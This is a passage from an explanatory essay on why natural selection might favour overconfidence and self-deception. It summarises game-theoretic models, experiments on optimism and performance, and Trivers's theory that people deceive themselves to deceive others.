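(*a* − *by* − *x*)*x*.

The part in brackets is his return per hour, which falls as either of them fishes more. Suppose *a* is 10 and *b* is 0.5. If both judge their returns accurately, each fishes for 4 hours and earns 16.

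Suppose one of them overestimates *a* by 0.53, so he thinks each hour brings in about half a unit more than it does. He fishes for 4.28 hours. The other finds the lake more crowded and cuts back to 3.93. If she had stayed at 4 hours, he would have lost 0.08 through his mistake. Because she cuts back, he gains 0.15 and ends up with 16.07, while she gets 15.44.

As in the coin example, a bias one-tenth as large would do only about a hundredth of the damage, but here it would still produce about a tenth of the gain. A small bias therefore always helps in this game, but someone who overestimated his return by more than 1.07 would do worse against a realist than another realist would.

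Selection favours a bias of

*t* = *b*²*a*/(4 + 2*b* − *b*²),

which is 0.53 with these numbers. Heifetz and colleagues prove that the whole population converges on this level from any starting mixture that contains every level of bias. The next table gives the payoffs, and also those for *b* = −0.5, where each person's effort helps the other. This might describe two farmers whose ditches drain both their fields. The favoured bias is then 0.91.

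| Payoff to | Against a realist, *b* = 0.5 | Against an optimist, *b* = 0.5 | With a realist, *b* = −0.5 | With an optimist, *b* = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Realist | 16.00 | 15.44 | 44.4 | 46.1 |
| Optimist | 16.07 | 15.51 | 44.6 | 46.3 |

In both cases the optimist earns more than a realist would in the same position. At the lake, optimism spreads until everyone earns 15.51 instead of 16, because they all fish too much. The farmers end up better off, with 46.3 each instead of 44.4, because realists dig too little. An optimistic farmer paired with a realist earns less than his partner, 44.6 against 46.1. Optimism still spreads in a large population, because its spread there depends on how optimists do on average compared with realists, not on who earns more within a pair.

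If *b* is zero, neither person affects the other and the favoured bias is also zero, as in the market models where traders take prices as given. Heifetz and colleagues say their method also applies to Kyle and Wang's 1997 model. In that model, just two informed traders compete, each one's trading affects the other's, and optimists take over the market.

The result depends on how rivals respond. At the lake, one person's extra effort makes the other cut back, which helps the optimist. Among the farmers, one person's extra effort encourages the other to work harder, which also helps the optimist. But if aggression provokes more aggression, and each side's aggression harms the other, Heifetz and colleagues' general formula implies that selection favours people who underestimate the return to aggression. The commitment argument therefore supports overconfidence only where a show of confidence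 makes rivals yield or partners work harder.

### Fearless and cautious fighters

In Gannon and Zhang's model, each player chooses whether to fight. Suppose the winner of a dispute gets 6, the loser gets 3, and fighting reduces each side's payoff by 2. The players are equally able, so each has an even chance of winning. If the rival is certain to fight, fighting brings an average of 4.5 − 2, or 2.5, while backing off brings 3, so a player who judges its chances accurately backs off.

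A player who thinks his chance of winning is above two-thirds will fight no matter what the rival does. If others can see this, accurate players give way to him and he gets 6 without a fight. But when two such players meet, they fight and average only 2.5.

Fearless players therefore do well when they are rare and badly when nearly everyone is fearless. If two cautious players always settle their dispute without fighting, so that one takes 6 and the other 3, the population is stable when 75% of it is fearless. More than half of all meetings then end in a fight, and each type averages 3.375, less than the 4.5 that a wholly cautious population would average. If cautious players do worse against each other, because they sometimes fight and sometimes both hold back, the stable share of fearless players can be as high as 86%.

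Slight overconfidence achieves nothing in this model. Someone who puts his chance at 60% backs off from a determined rival just as an accurate player does. In the lake example, each small increase in bias brought a small gain, up to the favoured level. Here a bias has to be large before rivals have any reason to respond to it, so it is harder to see how selection could build it up gradually from accurate beliefs.

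Confidence also does not deter anyone who would fight anyway. If fighting reduced each side's payoff by 1 instead of 2, even an accurate player would fight a determined rival, because he would average 3.5 by fighting and get 3 by not fighting. Everyone would then fight and earn the same. Heller and Winter (2020), in *Biased-Belief Equilibrium*, prove more generally that if either player has an action that is best whatever the other does, biased beliefs about an opponent's behaviour cannot produce any outcome that accurate players could not also reach.

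### Rivals who learn from experience

In the models so far, rivals know how confident their opponents are. *Learning, exploitation and bias in games* (McNamara, Houston and Leimar, 2021) models animals that know nothing about each other's minds and do not recognise one another. They live in small groups and repeatedly play a version of the Hawk–Dove game. Each animal keeps track of its rewards from playing Hawk and Dove, and usually chooses whichever has brought higher rewards.

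In one simulation, the prize was worth 2 and the loser of a fight lost 4. Most groups of ten settled into about five regular Hawks and five regular Doves. With exactly five of each, a Hawk would average 0.67 per contest and a Dove 0.44. Although Hawks do better, the Doves have learned the best response to others already playing Hawk, because a Dove that switched would face five Hawks and only four Doves, and would average 0.33.

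An individual that overvalues the prize can get the better role, that of a regular Hawk. It keeps playing Hawk when an unbiased animal would have given up, which makes Hawk less rewarding for the others, and some of them learn to play Dove. The biased animal often does worse in the short run than it would by playing Dove, but gains more later because its neighbours have changed their behaviour. An animal that is sure to become a regular Hawk gets a payoff of 0.67, compared with an average of about 0.56 for an unbiased animal that is equally likely to end up in either role.

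McNamara and colleagues let this bias evolve for 10,000 generations. In small groups, it settled at a level where animals valued the prize well above its true worth, but it almost disappeared in groups of 50. One animal has much less influence on what 49 others learn, and there is also less to gain, since with 25 Hawks and 25 Doves, a Hawk would average only about 0.04 more than a Dove.

Once the bias had spread, Hawks no longer did better than Doves, and average fitness had fallen. Most animals would have earned slightly more in each contest by playing Dove. But if an animal had played Dove more often, its neighbours would have learned to play Hawk more often.

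The same thing happened in two games about finding food, with one exception. In one game, some animals search for food and others scrounge what the searchers find. In groups of three or four, animals evolved to *undervalue* scrounging. Groups that small never settle into a stable division between searchers and scroungers, so there is no better role to secure.

McNamara and colleagues regard this kind of bias as genuine and the overconfidence in Johnson and Fowler's model as an artefact, because the contestants in that model cannot take the stakes into account. In their own model, however, animals overvalue the prize rather than their ability. McNamara and colleagues acknowledge that overestimating the chance of winning could have a similar effect on behaviour. That overestimate might not last as long, because an animal that thought it won 60% of its fights could learn otherwise by keeping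 count, whereas an inflated liking for food makes every meal seem better than it was, so experience does not correct it.

### When nobody can see the bias

These animals show that rivals only have to adapt to what an overconfident individual does, without knowing what it thinks. Heifetz and colleagues say the same of their own model. At the lake, a realist who had been fishing for 4 hours and responded to the optimist's hours from the day before would cut back to 3.93 hours after one day. But this takes repeated contact with the same few people, because a stranger who meets the optimist only once has no earlier behaviour to adapt to.

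If the realist neither knew of the bias nor adapted to it, she would fish for 4 hours as usual. The optimist would fish for 4.26 hours and earn 15.93, less than the 16 he would get by judging his returns correctly. Heifetz and colleagues work out what happens when the bias is hidden in a share *h* of meetings and visible in the rest. The favoured level is then

*t* = 2(1 − *h*)*b*²*a*/(8 + 4*b* − 2*b*² − *hb*³).

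At the lake, the level of overconfidence that selection favours falls from 0.53 to 0.26 if the bias is hidden half the time, to 0.05 if it is hidden nine times out of ten, and to zero if it is always hidden. So some overconfidence survives whenever rivals can sometimes detect it, but it may be too slight to matter if they seldom can.

Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya (2007), in *Evolution of Preferences*, proved more generally that when people cannot observe each other's preferences, any stable outcome must be a *Nash equilibrium*. This means that each person's action is the best reply to what the other actually does. At the lake, the only such outcome is 4 hours each. The theorem restricts what people do more than what they believe, so a hidden false belief can survive if it leads to the same actions as a true one.

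This explains why overconfident players did only as well as accurate ones when Gannon and Zhang assumed that confidence was hidden. They add that players too timid to ever fight would die out. But by their own figures, such players would do as well as everyone else once the population had settled, so selection would not remove them.

When preferences are visible, Dekel and colleagues' result poses a different problem for the commitment argument. They allow every possible preference to arise, and find that a stable outcome must then be efficient. The outcome among optimists at the lake is inefficient, because each earns 15.51 but would earn 16.67 if they all fished for 3.33 hours. Newcomers could act like optimists when they meet optimists, but fish for only 3.33 hours when they meet each other. They would do as well as the optimists in most meetings and better in the rest, so their descendants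 would spread. Heifetz and colleagues exclude such newcomers by letting people differ only in how optimistic they are. Gannon and Zhang acknowledge that their game has no stable distribution of preferences by Dekel and colleagues' standard.

There is little direct evidence that people hold biased beliefs because of the effect on others. Heller and Winter cite research in which people with clinical depression estimated the chances of good and bad events more realistically than healthy people did when they answered in public. Heller and Winter attribute the healthy people's bias partly to strategy, since depression impairs strategic reasoning. But depression also changes mood, memory and motivation, and people may say something hopeful in public without believing it.

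### What stops people from faking it?

Someone who judges the odds correctly could do better by pretending to be fearless than by being overconfident, as long as rivals believed her and gave way. An accurate person at the lake could announce that she will fish for 4.28 hours, wait for her rival to cut back to 3.93, and then fish for 4.02 hours, her best reply. She would earn 16.14, slightly more than the sincere optimist. If everyone could do this, nobody would take such announcements seriously, and both people would go back to fishing for 4 hours.

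Overconfidence keeps its advantage only if imitation has a drawback. Heifetz and colleagues borrow an argument from the economist Robert Frank, who suggested that reactions such as blushing reveal character because they are involuntary. A person who could consciously control them might lie better, but would also react more slowly to predators and enemies.

The model lets each individual display a level of optimism that differs from its actual level, with a penalty of *c* times the square of the difference. The displayed optimism that evolves at the lake hardly depends on *c*, but the actual optimism does.

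| Cost of faking (*c*) | Displayed bias | True bias |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.53 | 0.09 |
| 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.26 |
| 1 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| Too high for anyone to fake | 0.53 | 0.53 |

People therefore look more overconfident than they are, and the gap grows as faking gets easier. This doesn't fool rivals on average, because they know how much true optimism usually lies behind a display of confidence. Nobody has measured how hard confidence is to fake in real life, and the table shows that the size of the true bias depends heavily on this.

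Heller and Winter suggest other ways a biased belief could become both binding and visible. A person might read only a newspaper that supports one side, follow a religion or ideology passionately, or have a trait such as narcissism that biases all their judgments. Each of these is hard to drop when dropping it would be convenient, and other people can often observe it. Heller and Winter assume that people stick to their biases and that rivals interpret those biases correctly, but they do not model how such habits form.

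Even a commitment that nobody can fake could come from a preference instead of a false belief. In the lake game, someone who valued the act of fishing at 0.53 per hour would make exactly the same choices as someone who overestimated the catch by that amount. Spite would also work, since Heifetz and colleagues report earlier findings that, with these payoffs, a stable population could consist of people who treat a rival's loss of 1 as a gain of 0.2 to themselves. A fighter who loves danger, or who would rather be hurt than humiliated, could be as hard to intimidate as one who overrates his strength.

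A person might also commit to an action directly. *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*, by DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton, added this possibility to the same kind of game, with altruistic and spiteful players instead of optimists. Distorted preferences were then no longer the only evolutionarily stable type. The same is true of optimism at the lake. A newcomer with accurate beliefs who was visibly committed to fishing for 4.21 hours, as the optimists do, would earn 15.51 among them, as much as they do.

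DiGiovanni and colleagues then penalised complicated strategies. When players faced only one game, the stable type always played the ordinary Nash equilibrium action, without thinking about its rival. Distorted preferences could return when players faced many different games and each separate rule they used added to the penalty, because a single disposition produced a suitable response in every game.

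A general tendency to overrate oneself might save effort in the same way, but it would also affect tasks that people do alone, where they have nobody to influence. Heifetz and colleagues find that such tasks reduce the bias that selection favours exactly as much as meetings in which rivals cannot see the bias. If people spent half their time fishing on their own lakes, the favoured bias would fall from 0.53 to 0.26.

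## Does overconfidence raise ambition, persistence and performance?

Parents and coaches recommend confidence even for tasks with no rival to intimidate, such as finishing a degree or learning to skate. The psychologist William James argued in 1882 that believing in a goal is one of the conditions for reaching it. If so, overestimating one's chances might improve them, and people who judged their chances accurately would be at a disadvantage even when working alone.

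However, a belief that makes itself entirely true is not overconfident. Suppose a singer hits a high note 60% of the time if she gives herself a 60% chance, and 30% of the time if she gives herself a 30% chance. She does better if she is confident, but her estimate is accurate either way. People are overconfident only if their chances are still lower than they believe after the belief has improved them, and the remaining error can lead to bad decisions.

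### Trying harder

Confident people may work harder because they expect more from each hour. The extra work raises what they achieve but also tires them. Suppose a field yields 10 kilos of grain for each hour a farmer works, and the fatigue from working *h* hours harms him as much as losing *h*²/2 kilos. A farmer who judges the yield accurately works 10 hours and harvests 100 kilos, which is worth 50 after subtracting the harm from fatigue. A farmer who expects 12 kilos an hour works 12 hours and harvests 120 kilos, which is worth only 48, so his overconfidence improves his performance but lowers his fitness.

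The optimist in the coin example gained by working harder because effort had no downside for him. When effort has a downside, someone who works alone and correctly judges what he will gain from it already does the right amount. Extra effort helps only if a person would otherwise have been too lazy, or if other people respond to it, as they did in the example of the farmers with connected ditches.

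Confidence can also reduce effort. Bénabou and Tirole, in *Self-Confidence and Personal Motivation*, point out that ability can take the place of effort when all that matters is passing. For example, a student who needs 40 marks to pass and learns enough for 8 marks an hour has to study for 5 hours. If she thinks she learns enough for 10, she stops after 4 hours and fails. Bénabou and Tirole suggest that this temptation to coast explains why some people play down their past successes. The psychologist Jeffrey Vancouver and colleagues reported a similar effect in 2002. They raised the self-belief of 43 of 87 undergraduates playing a logic game, and these students did worse in the next game.

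Effort also affects how quickly people discover that they have misjudged their ability. *Rationally Misplaced Confidence* (Lemoine, 2018) studies rational learners for whom effort and ability reinforce each other. If working harder does not make their results more variable, they end up underconfident on average, because those who overrate themselves try hard and soon discover their error, while those who underrate themselves hardly try and so learn little. Lemoine finds lasting overconfidence only when extra effort makes results much more variable.

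### Keeping one's nerve

Confidence might also improve performance directly, without any change in effort. Compte and Postlewaite (2004), in *Confidence-Enhanced Performance*, give the example of a lawyer whose legs tremble in court when he remembers his defeats. In their model, his chance of winning depends on the share of wins among the cases he remembers. After some losses, he decides that the circumstances were unusual and doesn't count the case.

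Suppose winning a case is worth 100. Taking it means giving up safe work worth anything from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely. If the lawyer remembers winning a share *s* of his cases, his real chance of winning is 0.4 + 0.2*s*. He takes a case whenever he thinks it is worth more than the safe work.

| Losses he explains away | Chance he thinks he has | Real chance | Average gain over safe work, per case offered |
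|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% | 12.5 |
| 43% | 67% | 53% | 13.3 |
| 74% | 83% | 57% | 12.5 |
| 92% | 95% | 59% | 10.9 |

Moderate optimism helps a lawyer because he argues better in the cases he would have taken anyway. It also makes him take some cases when the safe work was worth more, but a small bias does little direct harm, so the better performance matters more. Compte and Postlewaite prove that some bias is always better than none if confidence improves performance at all. But a lawyer who explains away three-quarters of his losses does no better than one with accurate beliefs.

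This explanation comes closer than the contest explanation to meeting McKay and Dennett's requirement. They require a false belief to do something that a policy about how to act could not, and a rule about which cases to take would not steady the lawyer's legs. He would do better still if he could be optimistic in court and accurate in his office. If he kept the memories that make him feel 67% sure of winning but chose cases using his real chance of 53%, he would gain 14.2 per case. Compte and Postlewaite reply that correcting his estimate might remind him of past failures and so weaken his performance.

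It is also unclear why selection would inflate a belief to prevent trembling instead of reducing the trembling itself. Fear may be too useful in real danger for selection to weaken it. In that case, overconfidence again makes up for a drawback in another part of the mind.

The experiments that Compte and Postlewaite cite show that anxiety and mood can affect performance. In one, black students did worse on difficult verbal questions when the researchers described the test as a measure of ability. In another, Dutch volunteers reacted faster after watching a football victory and a puppy than after watching an execution. Neither experiment gave people an exaggerated view of their own ability. Some effects of this kind may also be hard to reproduce. In 2018 Paulette Flore and colleagues found no effect of gender stereotypes on the mathematics scores of about 2,000 Dutch high school students.

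### Making up for impatience

Bénabou and Tirole focus mainly on people who give up too easily because they care too much about the present. Suppose a task means losing 30 units of utility now for a probability *p* of gaining 100 later. It is worth doing if *p* is above 30%. Someone who values later rewards at only 60% of their worth compares 30 with 60*p*, so he acts only if he thinks *p* is above 50%.

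If he multiplies every probability by five-thirds, a 30% chance feels like 50% and he makes the right choice. (He is certain of success when the real chance is above 60%.) The next table shows his average gain if all values of *p* are equally common.

| He multiplies *p* by | He acts when *p* is above | Average gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 22.5 |
| 5/3 | 30% | 24.5 |
| 2.5 | 20% | 24.0 |
| 5 | 10% | 22.5 |

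Multiplying by more than five-thirds leads him into losing ventures. At a 20% chance, he loses 10 per attempt on average.

A rule of acting whenever the chance of success is above 30% would work just as well if he could keep to it. The day before, both the cost and the reward are in the future, so he discounts them equally and approves of the task. When the time comes to start, the cost is immediate and he wants to back out. He may then break an earlier resolution, but an inflated belief in his chance of success still motivates him.

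The inflated belief is useful only if his impatience is a mistake. If 40% of people die before they can collect the reward, he is right to value it at 60% of its full worth. He should then act only if his chance of success is above 50%, and optimism would harm him.

In Bénabou and Tirole's model, people protect their confidence by avoiding or forgetting bad news, and know that they tend to do this. Suppose 60% of people have a 40% chance of succeeding at a task, and the rest have a 70% chance. If everyone knows their own chance, only the more able people try, and the average gain across the population is 16. If everyone forgets their own chance, they all estimate it at 52% and try, and the average gain is 22. Most people then overestimate their chances, but the average estimate is correct because the more able people underestimate theirs.

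Forgetting bad news is harmful when the news would have kept people out of a losing venture. If half the population had a 20% chance of success and the other half a 90% chance, forgetting would lower the average gain from 30 to 25.

This theory explains why most people might overrate themselves, but it predicts overconfidence on average only if they fail to allow for their selective memories. Some people seem to fail at this. Managers who competed repeatedly in a workplace tournament, and learned their relative performance each time, still made overconfident forecasts and remembered their past results as better than they were. Those with rosier memories tended to make more overconfident forecasts.

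Bénabou and Tirole doubt that evolution simply built optimism into the brain. They note that overconfidence varies between tasks, that many people are underconfident, and that people work hard to defend their self-image. Such underconfidence is not a serious objection, since selection can raise the average of a trait that varies from person to person. The variation between tasks is harder to reconcile with one fixed bias.

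### Making up for caution

Zhang (2013), in *Evolutionary Justifications for Non-Bayesian Beliefs*, applies similar reasoning to risk aversion, the flaw of the forager who refused a worthwhile gamble. (Loss aversion, or minding losses more than equal gains, might call for a similar correction.) People in the model decide how much effort to put into finding a mate without knowing whether their ability is high or low. Zhang calculates the belief that would lead a cautious person to the choice with the most expected offspring:

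best odds = accurate odds × *u*′(low outcome)/*u*′(high outcome),

where the odds are those of having high ability, and *u*′ is the value the person puts on a little more reproductive success. With logarithmic utility, the last term is the high outcome divided by the low one. If high ability would lead to 4 surviving offspring and low ability to 2, after allowing for effort, someone with an accurate belief of 50% does best to believe 67%. A more cautious person, for whom *u*′ falls with the square of the outcome, does best to believe 80%. Someone indifferent to risk needs no bias, and someone who enjoys risk should underrate himself.

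Zhang acknowledges that the model does not cover how people could maintain such a belief as evidence accumulates, or why they evolved to be cautious. One suggestion is that caution helps a family line avoid extinction, while optimism raises the expected number of descendants. But someone whose optimism exactly offsets his caution takes the same risks as an accurate person who is indifferent to risk, so his caution no longer protects his line.

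In *Systematic Errors and the Theory of Natural Selection*, Waldman (1994) shows that an imperfect adaptation can be evolutionarily stable when inheritance is sexual. Selection might therefore leave two flaws that offset each other. In Waldman's example, as Compte and Postlewaite describe it, these are a dislike of effort and overconfidence about ability.

Suppose one gene controls laziness and another controls optimism. Lazy optimists have a fitness of 9 and hard-working realists 10. Lazy realists do too little and hard-working optimists do too much, so both have a fitness of 7. In a population of lazy optimists, changing either gene alone is harmful. A mutant with both changes would do better, and if it reproduced asexually, its descendants would take over. But if it mates with a lazy optimist, only a quarter of their children inherit both changes, while half inherit just one. The children's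 average fitness is 8.25, below the lazy optimists' 9, and the better combination disappears.

This result depends on large genetic steps. If optimism also did some harm in other activities, a slight fall in optimism would reduce that harm and hardly affect effort. A slight fall in laziness could then restore the lost effort. Repeated small changes such as these could remove both flaws.

### Testing whether optimism works

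Successful athletes and students are often optimistic, but ability could explain both their success and their optimism. To test whether optimism itself improves performance, Tenney, Logg and Moore (2015), in *(Too) Optimistic About Optimism*, randomly assigned people to be more or less optimistic. After a short practice test, they told some participants to expect a high score on the real test, usually 70%, and others to expect a low one, usually 30%. Other people, offered a prize for accuracy, predicted how the two groups would do.

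| Test | Actual score, hopeful group | Actual score, discouraged group | Predicted scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing ages from photographs | 42.7% | 39.4% | 60.7% and 46.5% |
| Mathematics, online | 45.3% | 44.0% | 67.3% and 54.9% |
| Mathematics, in person | 54.4% | 54.0% | 75.6% and 46.7% |
| Mathematics, repeated online | 38.4% | 45.0% | 64.7% and 50.1% |

The hopeful participants did not do reliably better in any of these tests. The discouraged group led in the last one, probably because its members happened to be better at mathematics to begin with.

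These results bear on overconfidence as well as confidence, because the age-guessing test compared very overconfident people with people whose expectations were nearly accurate. The hopeful group expected to get 66% right and got 43%, while the discouraged group expected 44% and got 39%. With 102 participants, the test could not rule out a modest benefit. Its result is compatible with anything from a drop in scores of about 2 percentage points to a rise of about 9.

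Optimism did increase persistence. In another experiment, 310 people looked for a character called Waldo in 12 crowded pictures and could give up on any picture. Those told to expect to beat 75% of other participants searched for 15.0 minutes on average, and those told to expect to be in the bottom quarter searched for 12.4 minutes. The more optimistic group found an average of 5.6 Waldos and the other group found 5.3, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

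If the difference was real, each additional Waldo took about nine minutes of extra searching, whereas the discouraged group found one about every two and a half minutes. People who give up first on the hardest pictures lose little by doing so. Participants also received a fixed payment, so those who searched longer earned less per minute.

Overconfidence may not have caused the extra persistence. The hopeful group expected to finish at the 59th percentile and the discouraged group at the 44th, and the study had no group without feedback. Underconfidence may have made some people give up early, in which case accurate beliefs might have produced the same persistence.

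Tenney and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with the same pattern. Thérèse Bouffard-Bouchard gave 64 undergraduates feedback that raised or lowered their confidence in a verbal task. The more confident students completed more problems but did not get more of them right.

Persistence might matter more in work that takes years, or in battle, where the side that gives up first loses. In a survey of 894 high school boys over two school years, those who were overconfident about sport showed some sign of trying harder later, but those overconfident about their intelligence did not. Neither kind of overconfidence predicted an improvement in ability.

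### Are positive illusions good for people?

The psychologists Shelley Taylor and Jonathon Brown argued in 1988 that positive illusions are a normal part of mental health. Compte and Postlewaite report that Taylor and Brown's review also suggested these illusions promote productive and creative work. McKay and Dennett base their case for adaptive false beliefs on the same illusions.

Randall Colvin and Jack Block replied in 1994 that neither the logic nor the evidence was strong enough to support Taylor and Brown's conclusion. The following year, with David Funder, they compared how people described themselves with how others assessed them. Those who rated themselves too favourably tended to have poorer social skills and psychological adjustment five years before and five years after the comparison.

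Some of this disagreement may come from confusing confidence with overconfidence. Suppose two boys think they are better than 80% of their classmates at football, but only one is right. If they are equally happy, being wrong has no benefit in itself. Yet researchers who measured overconfidence as believed rank minus real rank would find that overconfident boys are happier than accurate boys of the same ability, because they think more highly of themselves. A false belief could still be useful to a boy if no true belief would make him as happy.

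The high school survey also found that boys who were overconfident about sport or intelligence had better mental health when both were measured at once. But when the researchers followed the boys over time, they found little evidence that overconfidence led to better mental health later. The link may exist because happy boys tend to think well of themselves.

### Starting a business

In 1999 the economists Colin Camerer and Dan Lovallo reported an experiment on whether overconfidence makes people start too many businesses. Players decided whether to enter a market in which only a set number of entrants could succeed. The highest-ranked entrants, up to that number, shared $50, and every other entrant lost $10. If four could succeed and ten entered, the top four gained a total of $50 and the other six lost a total of $60.

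More people entered a competitive game when rank depended on skill than when it depended on chance. The difference was larger among players who had volunteered knowing that skill would matter. They seem to have overlooked that their rivals had volunteered for the same reason. *Overconfidence in Labor Markets* (2022) reports that people who overestimated how they ranked against others were more likely to choose markets that rewarded relative performance.

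*Overconfidence and Diversification* describes successful entrepreneurs as tending to be overconfident. But studying only the successful ones can make overconfidence look helpful even when it loses money on average. Suppose 100 overconfident people each try the earlier task, which costs 30 and pays 100, when their real chance of success is 20%. People who judge their chances accurately stay out, so all of the roughly 20 winners are overconfident. Together, though, the 100 people spend 3,000 and get back about 2,000.

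### Helping the group at one's own expense

Antonio Bernardo and Ivo Welch suggested in 2001 that overconfident entrepreneurs may benefit others by revealing information. Suppose hunters choose in turn between two valleys, and each has a private hint that is right 70% of the time. If the first two hunters both go left, a third whose own hint points right should follow them, because there is a 70% chance that left is correct. Later hunters should do the same, so hints after the first two don't affect anyone's choice, and the whole group may follow two people who were wrong.

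An overconfident hunter trusts his own hint too much and goes right. This reduces his chance of choosing correctly from 70% to 30%, but others who see him go learn what his hint was, and he gets nothing in return.

Bénabou and Tirole mention a similar possibility, that overconfidence helps the species by leading people to explore, forage and fight more than is good for them. That benefit alone is not enough for the trait to spread, because group members who judge their abilities accurately share the benefit without taking the risk.

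For example, suppose there are two groups of 100 people, and half of the first group and a tenth of the second are overconfident. In the first group, accurate people leave 12 descendants each and overconfident people leave 10. In the second group, which has less information, accurate people leave 6 and overconfident people leave 4. The overconfident share across both groups rises from 30% to 32%, because the better-informed group grows faster. But the share falls within each group, from 50% to 45% in the first and from 10% to 7% in the second. If the groups stay separate, the trait will eventually disappear from both. It can keep spreading only if groups regularly break up and re-form in a way that brings overconfident people together again.

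The combined share does not always rise, even at first. It would fall from 30% to 29% if accurate people in the second group left 9 descendants and overconfident people left 7.

*Overconfidence and Diversification* proposes a benefit that may not need competition between groups. It argues that cautious employers might prefer people who overestimate the accuracy of their private information, because such people help to spread risk. It offers a similar explanation for why overconfidence evolved.

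Suppose in every generation, people must settle in one of two valleys, and one will flood. Those in the safe valley leave 3 surviving children each, and those in the other leave 0.2. Everyone sees the same public sign, which is right 80% of the time. Each person also has a private hunch, which is right 70% of the time. A person who follows the sign leaves 2.44 surviving children on average, compared with 2.16 for one who follows a hunch.

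But in one generation out of five, the people who follow the sign are all wrong together, so in the long run their numbers grow by a factor of only about 1.75 per generation. Those who follow their own hunches are never all wrong at once, and their numbers grow steadily by a factor of 2.16. Someone who wanted the best chance of choosing the safe valley would follow a hunch only if he thought it was more than 80% accurate. Selection could therefore favour overprecision, the form of overconfidence that the contest models leave out, although a preference for making up one's own mind would spread the risk just as well.

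## Does believing one's own exaggeration make it more convincing?

In his 1976 foreword to Richard Dawkins's *The Selfish Gene*, the biologist Robert Trivers suggested in a single sentence that people deceive themselves to deceive others better. If animals deceive one another, selection should make them good at spotting deceit. It should then favour deceivers who are unaware of the truth, because they cannot give it away by accident.

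In an interview with Cook for *The Hidden Logic of Deception*, Trivers recalled that self-deception had seemed to challenge the core of Darwinism. He could not see why selection would produce excellent sense organs and then distort the information that reaches the conscious mind. His answer was that deceiving others helps only if they don't notice.

Trivers's theory of self-deception implies that people overrate themselves because this persuades allies, employers and mates to overrate them too. They benefit only if other people share their mistake. A fearless fighter, by contrast, can deter rivals even if they know he misjudges his chances.

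### What sincerity spares the liar

Suppose a builder finishes 60% of his jobs on time and tells a customer that he finishes 80%. If he knows this is false, he may look nervous. He also has to keep the invented figure consistent with everything else he says, which takes mental effort. And if the customer discovers the lie, she will probably be angrier than she would be about an honest mistake.

Von Hippel and Trivers (2011), in *The evolution and psychology of self-deception*, argue that self-deception helps with all these problems. A builder who sincerely believes the 80% has nothing to hide and no story to keep straight. If the facts come out, he can truthfully say he was mistaken.

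This gives a false belief a purpose that a bolder decision rule could not serve. For the builder, such a rule would be "say 80% when you believe 60%", which is lying, and the customer is watching for lies.

An animal can exaggerate convincingly without believing the exaggeration. *The Cocksure Conundrum* (Ronay, Maddux and von Hippel, 2022) describes male fig wasps with mandibles 50% larger than expected for their body size. These males fight less and mate more than others, but they do badly when they have to fight. A wasp's mandibles look the same whatever goes on in its brain. Self-deception is useful to people only if their faces, voices or answers would otherwise reveal what they really think.

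An example with made-up numbers shows how much depends on this. Suppose the contract is worth 10 to the builder. He has a 40% chance of getting it if he tells the truth and a 60% chance if the customer believes his exaggeration. If she catches him lying, he gets nothing and loses 5 from damage to his reputation. If he believes the exaggeration himself, he loses 1 because he takes on some jobs he cannot finish.

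| Chance that she catches a conscious lie | Honest builder | Lying builder | Self-deceived builder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4 | 5.45 | 5 |
| 10% | 4 | 4.9 | 5 |
| 20% | 4 | 3.8 | 5 |

Deceiving himself is the builder's best option only if the customer would catch more than about 9% of conscious lies. If she would catch fewer, he does better to lie knowingly. If the false belief lowered his payoff by more than 2, instead of by 1, he would do better to be honest than to deceive himself, however good she was at spotting liars.

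### Do people catch enough liars?

One of the main doubts about the theory comes from laboratory experiments, in which people do only slightly better than chance at telling lies from true statements. If a listener suspected 45% of lies and 40% of true statements, lying would raise the risk of suspicion by only 5 percentage points. In the builder's case, the difference would have to be about 9 points to make self-deception worthwhile.

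Von Hippel and Trivers think these experiments understate a liar's risk of being caught. In the experiments, the liar usually has little to lose, and so little reason to be nervous, and the listener is a stranger who cannot ask questions. In *Reflections on self-deception* (2011), their reply to commentators, they cite research in which training helped interviewers detect deception during police interrogations.

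The reply also cites a 2002 study by Hee Sun Park and colleagues of how people discover everyday lies. Participants mostly remembered learning the truth afterwards, from other people, physical evidence or a confession, and seldom from the way the liar behaved at the time. This helps von Hippel and Trivers in one way, since it means liars do get caught. But a customer who asks the builder's previous clients will learn that he finishes 60% of his jobs on time, whether or not he believes his own figure. His sincerity might spare him some of her anger, but it would not make the claim more convincing.

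Selection could also have produced better liars. One reason it might not have is that the reactions that give liars away may be too useful in other situations to lose, as Robert Frank argued about blushing. Nobody has shown this for the particular signs that listeners rely on.

### Does self-deception require knowing the truth?

The psychologist Steven Pinker accepts Trivers's reasoning but thinks psychologists apply it too widely. In *Representations and Decision Rules in the Theory of Self-Deception*, Pinker (2011) argues that people deceive themselves only if their minds contain both an accurate and a distorted version of the facts, and the part with the accurate version controls what the other part learns. They can then impress others with the distorted version while the accurate one keeps them in touch with reality. On this view, someone whose mind contains only the inflated version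 is simply mistaken.

Pinker cites an experiment by Nicholas Epley and Erin Whitchurch on people's flattering images of their own faces. He asks whether any evidence shows that the participants' brains also held a more accurate image, or were suppressing one.

The distinction matters for the evolution of overconfidence mainly because false beliefs do harm. A builder who believed the 80% figure while talking to customers but used the true one when planning his work would avoid most of the losses in the example. If he had only the false figure, it would affect every decision he made. Pinker gives the example of someone who always dresses too warmly and sets his thermometer to read 5° too high. He would then dress correctly, but he would also miss a frost and leave his potted plants outside to freeze.

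Pinker rejects the idea that people evolved to be overoptimistic to motivate themselves, because a bolder decision rule would have the same effect without requiring false beliefs. He makes an exception for deceiving others, because an audience may respond to a person's beliefs as well as his actions.

Von Hippel and Trivers listed ten questions raised by commentators, the first being whether self-deception requires two versions of the truth, and concluded that none called for major changes to their theory. They count biased searching for information as self-deception. A builder who never checks his records, for example, protects his belief, though he may not know the true figure even unconsciously. It is reasonable to call this self-deception, but if he doesn't know the true figure, he loses the advantage of having an accurate version to fall back on.

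Another commentary, *Protesting too much*, suggests that self-deception has a different purpose, sending signals to oneself. A man might give to charity partly to convince himself that he is generous, even if nobody else finds out. It also recalls the old idea that people who insist too strongly betray their own doubts. If listeners think this way, a self-deceiver has to be sincere without being emphatic to convince them.

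### Paying people to impress an employer

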